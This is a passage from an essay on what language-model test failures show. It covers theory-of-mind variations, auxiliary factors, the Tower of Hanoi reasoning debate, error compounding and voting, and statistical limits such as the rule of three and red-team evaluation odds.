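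This is a fair answer to the charge of a double standard, but it has a drawback. Ullman accepts that someone could still deny theory of mind to a future model that passed all the classic tests and his variations. If so, failures count against a model while successes count only a little in its favour, and a defender of the model can fairly ask what would count as good evidence for it.

### Lower confidence instead of refutation

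The same kind of argument appears in many disputes about language models. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call it the robustness strategy in *Deflating Deflationism*. They introduce it with a student who does well on his tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor begins to wonder whether he has been cheating or has memorised the answers to questions she reused.

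They set the argument out in three steps:

1. If a model has a capability, it should perform robustly on every type of task for which that capability is enough.
2. There is a task of this type on which the model fails.
3. We should therefore lower our confidence that the model has the capability, because the capability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

The first step is only that a capable model should perform robustly. Such a model can still fail because of something else in the test, so the failure in the second step does not refute the claim outright. Grzankowski and colleagues think an isolated failure is rarely enough to rule out a capability that a model otherwise seems to have.

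How far confidence should drop after a failure depends on what could explain it. The tutor's suspicion is reasonable because memorised answers would explain both the good results on her tests and the bad results elsewhere, while a headache would explain only one bad afternoon. Ullman is similarly cautious, answering "Probably not" to the question of whether theory of mind has emerged in language models.

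Memorisation is hard to prove because developers rarely publish their training data. Writing new questions helps, but Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a new story may differ from a familiar one only in the characters' names, and nobody has settled how different it must be. Kosinski's forty new tasks ruled out the simplest form of memorisation, in which GPT-4 had already read those same stories with their answers. Because most of the stories were about a character who knows the truth, the tasks also tested whether GPT-4 always treated the character as mistaken, as Ullman's changes had done for GPT-3.5.

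### What belongs to theory of mind?

The first step of the robustness strategy assumes that we know which tasks a capability is enough for. Grzankowski and colleagues call the difficulty of deciding this the specificity problem. Their example is belief. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts what they believe. If that discomfort is part of having a belief, a system that never feels it has no beliefs, but on a much looser definition, a chess computer has beliefs.

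Whether the transparent bag is a fair test of theory of mind depends on the definition. If theory of mind means keeping track of who believes what, a model could have it and still fail because it doesn't take into account that people can see through clear plastic. If it includes working out what people learn from what they see, then this is a failure of theory of mind. Some of Ullman's other stories avoid the problem. Working out that Mark knows where he put the cat, for example, takes no knowledge of materials.

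Two years after Ullman's first paper, Hu, Sosa and Ullman traced the dispute to a different ambiguity. "Having" theory of mind can mean giving the answers people give, or reaching them by the same kind of computation. They imagine an engineer who hears that animals pass a self-recognition test if they see a red dot on their forehead in a mirror and touch it. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes the test but does not recognise itself. They think most of the evidence for theory of mind in language models concerns answers, while most of the evidence against it is meant to show that the computation differs, so both sides could be right.

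That is too generous to the early claims. GPT-3.5 also failed to answer as people would be expected to about a bag that Sam had filled herself. It failed on those stories by either definition. The two sides disagreed partly about which stories a claim of theory of mind should cover.

*Understanding Large Language Models* objects that Ullman's inference is valid only if a mind either has an ability or lacks it, whereas theory of mind varies by degree even among people. This is a good objection to his statement that the simplest explanation is that the models "haven't learned yet anything like Theory-of-Mind", since a model might have learned some of it. But his multiplication argument doesn't depend on an all-or-nothing view of ability. Someone who has memorised a table of products hasn't partly learned long multiplication. Even if ability comes in degrees, there is still the question of how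 the model got its answers.

### Why GPT-4 failed on the transparent container

Natalie Shapira and her colleagues tested Ullman's kind of change more systematically in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), applying it to Kosinski's stories. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got only 18.8 per cent of the transparent-container stories right. Kosinski had found that GPT-4 solved 90 per cent of his tasks about mislabelled containers. Guessing between the two foods would have been right half the time, so the label seems to have misled both models.

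After this result, the argument no longer needed a special rule about outliers, because GPT-4's average performance on stories with transparent containers was very poor. A claim that GPT-4 reliably tracked what characters believe was false if it covered such stories.

Pi and colleagues then tried to find out which step the models were missing. They took 14 stories. In one, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label and is delighted, and the model had to say which of the two she loves eating. They wrote several versions of each story, each spelling out one thing that a human reader would take for granted, and ran every version 20 times on each model.

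| Version of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22 per cent | 20 per cent |
| The container is "see-through" | 19 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37 per cent | 40 per cent |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33 per cent | 36 per cent |
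| She reads the label, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54 per cent | 90 per cent |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference. Saying that Anna looked at the container helped somewhat, and saying that she recognised what was inside raised GPT-4's score from 20 to 90 per cent.

The last version might have helped only because it mentions Anna's thoughts or puts more words between the label and the answer. Pi and colleagues tested both possibilities with GPT-4, which got 56 per cent right when Anna "visualizes" what is inside and 27 per cent right when she recognises what the label says. So mentioning her thoughts explained some of the improvement, and the extra distance explained very little. A large part of the improvement seems to come from saying that she knows the contents.

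This is better evidence about GPT-4 than a count of failures alone. A model that always completed such stories with the word on the label would not have reached 90 per cent. GPT-4 could use the fact that Anna knew what was in the container, but usually did not infer this from her looking at it.

Whether the experiment shows that GPT-4 has theory of mind depends, again, on the definition. Pi and colleagues think a model can fail the original task without lacking the capacity, but also that inferring what someone knows from what they can see is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. The second point seems to me more important, because the helpful sentence comes close to stating the belief that the model was supposed to infer. The experiment shows a partial ability in GPT-4 and hardly any in GPT-3.5, which reached only 54 per cent with the same help.

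### What newer models get right

Ullman expected later models to pass his variations. He refused to provide a systematic set of them because developers could train on it, and a model might then pass the known variations without learning the principle behind them. His own paper has been public since 2023, so a later model's success on his exact variations is weak evidence that it has learned the principle.

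de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on seven of his eight changes, with two questions for each. They were interested in reasoning models, which developers train to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. Each answer could earn a full point, half a point for coming close or for a correction when questioned, or nothing.

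Anthropic's Claude scored 10 out of 14 points with reasoning on and 7 with it off. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 9.5, and DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini both scored 9. The reasoning models got nearly everything right in the stories about containers with misleading labels, where GPT-3.5 had failed almost completely.

In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, writes a label and then reads "nike shoes" on the box. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer and pointed out that Jake had put the toys in himself.

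De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes a model find the right answer more reliably but doesn't give it a new way of thinking about minds. They draw on a 2025 study by Yang Yue and colleagues, which found that training a model to reason mostly helps it produce answers it could already reach some of the time. Claude reconsidered its answer about the shoe box when asked "why?", which fits this conclusion, but the question may have suggested that the first answer was wrong. The evidence is also thin because there were only 14 questions, and Claude with its reasoning switched off is not the same as the model before that training. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't quantify the effect.

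Their results also include a failure that Ullman could have predicted. No model solved the stories in which the moved object is in a transparent container, or those in which it sits on something instead of in it. GPT-5 got half marks for the transparent containers, and every other score was zero. In one story, Lin moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase while Adu is out. In its reasoning, Claude described this as a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest, although he would see the flower on the suitcase when he came in.

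De Haan and colleagues suggest that such stories require the reader to picture the scene, which a language model may be unable to do. That is possible, but they did not test this explanation, whereas Pi and colleagues tested theirs. Judging by its reasoning, Claude seems to have recognised a familiar type of story and given the usual answer, as Ullman suspected models do.

A benchmark that de Haan and colleagues quote from earlier work points the same way. It includes false-belief questions, where the character is mistaken, and true-belief questions, where the character is right. OpenAI's o3-mini can spend more or less effort on reasoning:

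| o3-mini's reasoning effort | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5 per cent | 65.5 per cent | 64.0 per cent |
| Medium | 90.5 per cent | 38.5 per cent | 64.5 per cent |
| High | 99.5 per cent | 28.5 per cent | 64.0 per cent |

With more reasoning effort, the model's score over both kinds of question did not improve, and it increasingly treated characters as mistaken when they were right. A test of false beliefs alone would have shown it approaching a perfect score. OpenAI's larger o1 did not follow this pattern. It stayed above 95 per cent on false beliefs at every level of effort, and rose from 37 to 49 per cent on true beliefs. That is still a poor score, and GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, got 80.5 per cent of the true-belief questions right.

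Trott and colleagues tested both kinds of belief in 41 smaller models whose weights are public. They used 192 versions of 12 stories in which a character either sees or doesn't see somebody move an object. Only 14 of the models reliably changed their answers in the right direction depending on what the character had seen. The best model got 74.5 per cent right and the average was 56.4 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent for people. We can't infer much from these results about the leading systems of 2026, because the largest model in the main sample had 32 billion parameters and none could write out its reasoning. But they show that the ability is still inconsistent in models that many people can run themselves.

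Games can test theory of mind without a familiar story. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models and people played repeatedly against computer opponents. In one game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect, and the employer adapts to what the employee seems to expect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people in this game. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it did better than people and adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit the opponent.

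This is stronger evidence than another correct answer about a mislabelled bag, because the player has to respond to an opponent who is also responding to the player. But a higher score can still be misleading. The average payoff of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in the employee game rose from 14.2 to 22.4 when the researchers told it to predict the employer's choice before making its own, even though its predictions were right less often than a coin toss.

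GPT-5's success does not show that Ullman was wrong about GPT-3.5, because they are different models. It does count against the view that the failures of 2023 proved no language model could track beliefs, but Ullman never claimed that. De Haan and colleagues argue that the earlier models already had most of the necessary skills and that odd prompts merely disturbed them. To support that, someone would have to get the earlier models themselves to succeed. Pi and colleagues partly did so with GPT-4, but their results with GPT-3.5 were little better than chance. They couldn't run their last two checks on GPT-3.5 because the version they had used was no longer available.

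## When does a failure come from the test rather than from a missing ability?

When a model fails a test, as GPT-4 failed the stories about transparent containers, it may lack either the ability the test is supposed to measure or something else the test requires.

Millière and Rathkopf call a cause of failure that isn't part of the ability under test an auxiliary factor. They take the idea from psychology. An animal that ignores a spot on its forehead when it looks in a mirror may be unable to recognise itself, or it may not care about the spot. In their view, testers unknowingly create such factors when they give a model less help than they would give a person, or include a step that is trivial for people but hard for models.

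### Three kinds of auxiliary factor

The most familiar failures of this kind come from an extra task hidden in the test. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways to test whether a language model is sensitive to grammar. In one, they showed it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked which sentence was better. In the other, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. The second method often gave better results. A model that assigns a higher probability to "has" than to "have" after "every child" is sensitive to the rule, even if it can't answer a question about it.

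Millière and Rathkopf require that such a demand lower the score and be conceptually separate from the ability being tested. Having to answer questions about grammar meets both conditions. The second is harder to apply when people disagree about what belongs to an ability, as they did about seeing through clear plastic.

A model can also fail a test because it got less help than the people it is compared with. In one comparison, people received instructions, training and feedback, while models received only the sentences. The people did better at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in each prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

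A model can also fail because it has too little computation for the problem. Letting it write out its reasoning gives it more, but also changes the text it works from. Jonas Geiping and his colleagues built a model that avoids this complication by refining its internal state repeatedly before producing a word, with the number of repetitions set by the tester. Millière and Rathkopf gave it a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in mason jars to make lamps, but needs larger jars because the (blank) were too big. The model ranked "jars" higher with few repetitions, but with more it ranked "glow sticks" higher, which is correct. This is a single example, but Geiping and his colleagues found that extra repetitions also raised scores on reasoning benchmarks.

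Finally, one process inside a model can interfere with another. Neel Nanda and his colleagues trained a network to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 10 plus 5 is 3. The network memorised answers from its training examples and also developed a general method. For a while it had both, and the memorised answers kept it from doing well on new sums until further training removed them.

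One objection is that an ability which other parts of the model can suppress is just a fragile ability. Millière and Rathkopf answer that researchers can isolate the general method inside the network and see that it works. That is a good answer to someone who claims the method isn't there, but it doesn't help someone who needs right answers, because the network as a whole still gets the sums wrong. This kind of evidence is also much easier to get from a network trained on one kind of sum than from a commercial chatbot.

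### Why models miscounted the letters in "strawberry"

Language models became well known for miscounting the *r*'s in "strawberry", which has three. They make this mistake because of how they receive text. A model might receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", each represented by a number from a fixed list. The number for "berry" doesn't show that the token contains two *r*'s, so the model can count correctly only if it has learned the token's spelling from its training text. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore compare the failure to a problem of perception rather than thought. Someone who had heard a foreign word but never seen it written would have similar difficulty counting its letters.

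A tester can easily check this explanation by putting spaces between the letters, so that the model receives roughly one token per letter. If the explanation is right, the model's count should improve, and for a word as short as "strawberry" it should nearly always be correct. On longer strings, however, the models that Dai and Fan tested lost count even when commas separated the letters, so hidden letters can't explain those errors.

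The failure refutes the claim that a model reliably counts letters in ordinary text, which matters to someone who wants help with word puzzles. But it is weak evidence about whether the model can reason.

### Moses, Noah and the surgeon

People also make predictable mistakes on questions they know enough to answer. When someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, even though they know the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. According to Grzankowski and colleagues, early or smaller language models often gave the same answer.

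Grzankowski and colleagues compare the Moses illusion in people to a mistake that models make with an old riddle. A father and son are in a car crash, and the father dies. At the hospital, the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models reliably gave this answer, but they also gave it when someone changed the riddle so that the mother had died, or emphasised that the surgeon was a man. One user concluded that AI was still just regurgitating text. The researchers think that people and models may both be giving a familiar answer too quickly to a familiar question, and nobody concludes from the Moses illusion that people can't reason.

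The parallel works as a reply to that user. If quick association can produce a wrong answer in people who can reason, a wrong answer of this kind doesn't prove that a model can't reason, or that it can. We have other evidence that people can reason, as with the adults who got false-belief stories wrong. With a model, the tester has to look for that evidence, for instance by asking separately who built the Ark, or by telling the model to check each detail of the riddle before answering.

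The two mistakes also differ in how much they matter. Someone who answers "two" to the question about Moses has arguably answered the question the speaker meant to ask, because the number is the same for Noah. If the riddle emphasises that the surgeon is a man, "his mother" is wrong. Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge that people may get the altered riddle wrong less often than models do, but give no figures for how often people get it wrong. They offer both comparisons only as suggestive.

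### Apple's four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) started a much larger argument about why models fail. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size could be increased one step at a time.

The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, two groups of checkers swap places along a row. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own agent is also there. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

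The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 answers from each model at each size. A program checked every move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

On small puzzles, ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models, and sometimes better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds dropped to almost zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs. As the puzzles approached the size at which a reasoning model's accuracy collapsed, the model began to write less reasoning, although it had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems, and that current methods may be meeting "fundamental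 barriers to generalizable reasoning".

Shojaee and colleagues also put an algorithm for the solution in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. This seems the most damaging result, since following a method should be easier than finding one. But the method for the Tower of Hanoi is so well known that the models had probably learned it already, so supplying it may have added little. To address this, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with Checker Jumping and again saw no real improvement. But that algorithm tries each legal move and backtracks when it gets stuck, so a model that follows it still has to search for the solution.

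### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* and blamed the design of the test, beginning with the limit on output. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a full solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 discs and about 82,000 for 13, which exceeds the 64,000 allowed. No model could have passed with 13 discs, however well it reasoned, and Shojaee and colleagues later removed the puzzles with more than 12.

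But the models failed much earlier than that. A solution for eight discs takes only about 2,600 tokens. An earlier version of the reply put the limit at six or seven discs, close to where the failures began, because it assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves again at every step. Lawsen corrected the calculation after readers objected that models don't do this.

Lawsen then argued that the models stop early because they treat the answer as too long, whether or not it is. One model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". If this explained the failures, the answers would be correct up to the point where they stop. Shojaee and colleagues found that they weren't. The first wrong move typically came around move 100 of 1,023 with ten discs, and around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight.

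*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. In a seven-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which needs at least 127 moves, the model made 22 correct moves and then tried to put a disc on top of a smaller one. It continued with illegal moves and, after move 63, wrote that all the discs had arrived.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether models fail the Tower of Hanoi puzzle because the answer is too long. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the previous one had reached. In ten trials at each size from three to ten discs, the model still failed consistently from about eight. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at only four discs. In most trials the copies made no illegal moves, but kept moving discs back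 and forth without finishing. The length of the answer therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Lawsen had also tried asking for a program that would print the solution for 15 discs, which is shorter than a list of the moves. Several models did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen admits running too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and compare the request to a student asking to use software in an integration exam. That reply is fair if the claim is about carrying out a long procedure. It is less convincing as a defence of their conclusion about reasoning in general, because a sensible person who had to produce 1,023 moves might also write a program.

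### Puzzles without a solution

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was simpler and plainly right. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and the Apple test had scored every answer to those puzzles as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues now use at most five pairs. They say their finding still holds because their models mostly failed from three pairs on, and the puzzle with three pairs can be solved in 11 crossings.

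A puzzle with a long solution isn't necessarily difficult. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini only river-crossing puzzles that have solutions, and it reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. A simple routine solves this puzzle. One pair ferries the others over, one pair at a time, and returns by itself after each trip except the last. The 197 crossings alternate between these two kinds of trip, and every actor always has his own agent beside him. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences work.

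Gemini also had little trouble with two-person boats, the size used in the three-pair puzzle that most of the models Apple tested failed. This suggests that those failures came from weaknesses in particular models rather than a limit they all share.

### How small errors compound

A model could know exactly what to do and still fail a long puzzle through occasional slips. The arithmetic is the same as for the 20-token answer: with accuracy *p* per move, the chance of *m* correct moves in a row is *p*<sup>*m*</sup>, if the slips are independent. Ten discs need 1,023 moves, so a model that gets 99.9 per cent of its moves right has a chance of

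0.999<sup>1023</sup> ≈ 0.36

of finishing without a mistake. In other words, it fails nearly two times out of three. The table gives the chance of a flawless solution for other sizes and accuracies.

| Discs | Moves | 99 per cent accuracy per move | 99.9 per cent | 99.99 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73 per cent | 97 per cent | 99.7 per cent |
| 8 | 255 | 8 per cent | 77 per cent | 97 per cent |
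| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003 per cent | 36 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically zero | 2 per cent | 66 per cent |

To solve ten discs 95 per cent of the time, a model could afford only about one error in 20,000 moves.

Some of the results fit this explanation well. DeepSeek R1 solved 18.2 per cent of the puzzles with eight discs, which implies about 99.3 per cent accuracy per move. At the same accuracy, it would solve nine discs about 3 per cent of the time, or less than once in 25 attempts. Its collapse at nine discs is therefore roughly what we would expect from compounding errors, even without a sudden loss of ability.

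Compounding errors explain only part of the drop in Claude's success rate. It was nearly perfect with five discs but hardly ever succeeded with eight or more. If "nearly perfect" means 24 correct answers out of 25, the same accuracy per move would give a success rate of about 71 per cent with eight discs and 26 per cent with ten. Its individual moves must therefore have become less accurate as the puzzles grew.

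Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random slips by running R1 at temperature zero. R1 then collapsed at eight discs instead of nine. But temperature zero removes only the errors caused by random token sampling. A model can still give a wrong move the highest probability, and one wrong move among the 255 needed for eight discs makes the answer wrong.

### A million moves without a mistake

If slips are the problem, correcting them should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on a tower of 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that OpenAI had not trained to reason at length. For each move, their system worked as follows:

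1. It gave the model a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the position that would result.
2. It discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such answers were more often wrong.
3. It kept asking until one answer had three more votes than any other.
4. It passed the winning position to a new call of the model, which saw nothing of the earlier history except the last move.

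Voting reduces errors very quickly. Suppose that the right answer has probability *p* and that all wrong votes go to the same rival, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves, and the chance of finishing the whole puzzle without a mistake is about 99.9 per cent. Without voting, that chance would be practically zero.

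The formula assumes that errors in separate calls are independent. This was roughly true. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 positions, no position produced an error both times. In the full run, one step took 18 rounds of voting, but the system solved the puzzle without any errors.

Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate for a single move hardly changed as they added discs, so a taller tower doesn't seem to make the next move harder for a model that sees only the current position. In an ordinary attempt, the model must also cope with a growing record of everything it has written, which might explain why Claude's moves became less accurate. The comparison isn't direct, because their experiment used different models and supplied the strategy. Errors in long tasks can also have more than one source. *LEAD* (2026) uses a format for the Tower of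 Hanoi and Checker Jumping that lets testers tell whether the model chose the wrong move or worked out the resulting position incorrectly.

The whole system, rather than the model alone, achieved the million-move success. People supplied the strategy and divided the task into single moves, while a program kept track of the position, counted the votes and threw out suspicious answers. The experiment changed the background conditions, so it doesn't refute Apple's finding that models fail when they have to write a long solution in one go.

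Voting works only if the right answer is already the most probable one at each step, so it would achieve nothing with UNIFORM, the imaginary model that picks its tokens at random. The experiment therefore supports the claim that GPT-4.1 mini itself usually makes the right next move when it has the strategy and the current position. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately didn't test whether it could find the strategy, although they mention that models most often suggest this same one when they aren't given any.

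### When an excuse can't be tested

A defender of the model could find something to blame in almost every failed test. To show that it caused the failure, the defender should name the factor, predict what will happen without it, and then remove it while changing as little else as possible. Otherwise, it is easy to keep changing the prompt until something works and then blame the failure on whatever changed last.

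By this standard, Lawsen's output limit was a good excuse that turned out to be mostly wrong. It predicted failure at 13 discs but did not explain failure at eight. The later version, in which the models stop because of "actual token limits or perceived ones", is much harder to refute. If the only sign of a perceived limit is that the model failed, the excuse can explain a collapse at any size. Asking for a few moves at a time made it testable again, because each answer was then too short for a perceived limit to stop the model, and Gemini still failed.

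Removing a factor can also give away the answer. Taylor Webb and his colleagues found that models did well at letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and his colleagues blamed the drop on counting, because a model has to count positions to find the right letter in an unfamiliar alphabet, and models count badly without tools.

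To test whether trouble with counting explains the failures, a tester could give the model a program interpreter. If the model used the interpreter only to count and then solved the puzzles, this would support the explanation. If it wrote a program that solved the whole analogy, the result would be about a different ability. The tester should also check counting separately, by asking which letter comes two places after another in the shuffled alphabet. If the model answers those questions correctly but still fails the analogies, the failures need another explanation.

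When two explanations predict the same answers, Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking at the computation inside the model, which might reveal a working method that something else suppresses. They warn, though, that a circuit can look relevant but contribute little to what the model does, so researchers also have to show that the circuit affects the model's answers.

An excuse becomes unfalsifiable when its defender can't name any result that would count against it. This can happen when the defender blames a new factor each time removing the last one fails to help, or blames something that is part of the ability itself. For example, saying that a model could solve the ten-disc puzzle if it didn't lose track of the discs only describes the failure, because keeping track of them is a large part of solving the puzzle.

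## How much evidence does one failure or a clean record carry?

If a tester has looked for auxiliary factors and found none, a failure is evidence against the model's ability. One such failure refutes the claim that the model always succeeds, but it only makes the claim that the model succeeds reliably less likely. A short calculation shows by how much.

### Ten successes and one failure

Suppose one person thinks a model succeeds at a task 95 per cent of the time, and another thinks 60 per cent. The model tries once and fails. The chance of this was 5 per cent if the first person is right and 40 per cent if the second is, so the failure is 0.40 / 0.05 = 8 times as probable at the lower success rate. Statisticians call this figure the likelihood ratio. It measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another.

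A success favours the higher rate, but only by 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6 to 1. When attempts are independent their likelihood ratios multiply, so ten successes favour the higher rate by

(0.95 / 0.60)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 99

to 1. If the model succeeds ten times and fails once, the whole record favours 95 per cent by 99 / 8, or about 12 to 1. In this comparison one failure cancels between four and five successes.

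How confident someone should be after the test also depends on what they believed before it, because the likelihood ratio multiplies their earlier odds. A person who thought the two rates equally likely should now be about 93 per cent sure of the higher one. A sceptic who began at 50 to 1 against the higher rate should still favour the lower one, by about 4 to 1. Ullman's advice to start from a sceptical position concerns these earlier odds.

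The same failure counts more against a stronger claim. If the first person had said 99.9 per cent instead of 95, the failure would favour the 60 per cent hypothesis by 400 to 1. The ten successes would offset only part of that, so the whole record would still favour 60 per cent by a little over 2 to 1. The ratio against a universal claim is infinite, because a failure would be impossible if the claim were true.

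A likelihood ratio compares only the hypotheses someone has proposed. Ten successes in eleven attempts are almost exactly as likely at a success rate of 85 per cent as at 95 per cent, so evidence that favours 95 per cent over 60 per cent doesn't establish that the rate is 95 per cent. When a result is equally likely under two hypotheses, as with Ullman's hundred easy products, the ratio is 1 and the result gives no reason to prefer either.

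### The rule of three

People often want to know how reliable a model is when it hasn't failed yet. If its failure rate is *f*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all succeed is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual convention is to reject any failure rate that would have made the clean record less than 5 per cent likely. Solving

(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 100 clean attempts the limit is about 3 per cent, and after 1,000 it is about 0.3 per cent.

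This is the rule of three. It is best known from a 1983 article by James Hanley and the epidemiologist Abby Lippman-Hand, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, traces discussion of the rule in medical journals back to 1975. Doctors needed it because their records are often short and contain no failures. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, by Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), addressed it to surgeons who claimed no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon with 50 such operations and no deaths can rule out only a death rate above about 6 per cent.

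The table turns the rule round and gives the number of attempts needed to support a claim at 95 per cent confidence.

| Claimed success rate | Attempts needed with no failures | With one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 29 | 46 |
| 95 per cent | 59 | 93 |
| 99 per cent | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9 per cent | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The second column follows from the equation above. For the third, the tester adds the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none and finds the *n* at which the total falls to 5 per cent. *Binomial Distribution* (Collins 2010), a US Army manual on such calculations, gives the general method for any number of failures. Its opening example gives 29 and 46 for 95 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence, but those are the figures for 90 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence. The correct figures for the example are 45 and 77. The two percentages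 are easy to swap, but reliability is a property of the model, while confidence describes how rarely the test would pass a model that falls short of it.

One failure in 299 attempts therefore doesn't refute a claim of 99 per cent reliability, because the observed failure rate is about a third of one per cent and the claim allows one per cent. But the upper limit on the true failure rate rises to about 1.6 per cent, so the test no longer establishes the claim, and the tester needs more attempts.

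Extending the test to 473 attempts after a single failure makes it slightly too easy to pass, though. A model that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of 299 attempts. With the extension, its overall chance of passing rises to about 7.6 per cent. A tester who wants to allow one failure should decide that before starting.

An upper limit is also a poor estimate of the failure rate. After 299 clean attempts, someone who started by treating every failure rate as equally likely would put the chance of failure on the next attempt at 1 in 301, about a third of the limit. Another common "neutral" starting point gives 1 in 600. Because of such disagreements, *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should give up on neutrality and use what they already know about the risk. It also warns that cautious upper limits can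 backfire when people use them in later calculations.

One reason, given in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, is that combining several limits compounds their pessimism. If a model has done each of the ten steps in a job 300 times without failing, the limit for each step is about 1 per cent, and combining the ten limits suggests that the whole job could fail nearly 10 per cent of the time. But if every step did fail 1 per cent of the time, 3,000 attempts without a failure would be very unlikely. If the steps fail independently, the record is as good as 300 clean runs of the whole job, so the limit for the job is also about 1 per cent.

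### A clean record or one observed harm

Safety testers usually send a model hundreds of requests for something harmful and count its failures, meaning the times it complies. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks which result would be more informative about the model's safety, a clean record or exactly one harmful output.

Kaur compares two hypotheses. On the riskier one, the model produces harm on a share *p* of prompts, and on the safer one it does so half as often. For *n* independent prompts, the likelihood ratios in favour of the riskier hypothesis are

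clean record: [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]<sup>*n*</sup>

one harm: 2 × [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]<sup>*n* − 1</sup>.

The fraction in brackets is slightly below 1 because every harmless answer is slightly more probable under the safer hypothesis. The 2 appears because a harmful answer to any given prompt is twice as probable under the riskier one.

When *p* is small, the clean record favours the safer hypothesis by about *e*<sup>*np*/2</sup> to 1, and one harm favours the riskier by about 2*e*<sup>−*np*/2</sup> to 1. These are equal when *np* = ln 2, so the crossing point is

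*p* ≈ 0.693 / *n*.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so the crossing is at about 0.13 per cent. The algebra is correct. The table converts Kaur's results for a test of this size into odds and adds the crossing.

| Harm rate on the riskier hypothesis | Clean record | One harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 13.7 to 1 for the safer | 6.8 to 1 for the safer |
| 0.5 per cent | 3.7 to 1 for the safer | 1.8 to 1 for the safer |
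| 0.13 per cent | 1.4 to 1 for the safer | 1.4 to 1 for the riskier |
| 0.1 per cent | 1.3 to 1 for the safer | 1.5 to 1 for the riskier |
| 0.01 per cent | 1.03 to 1 for the safer | 1.9 to 1 for the riskier |

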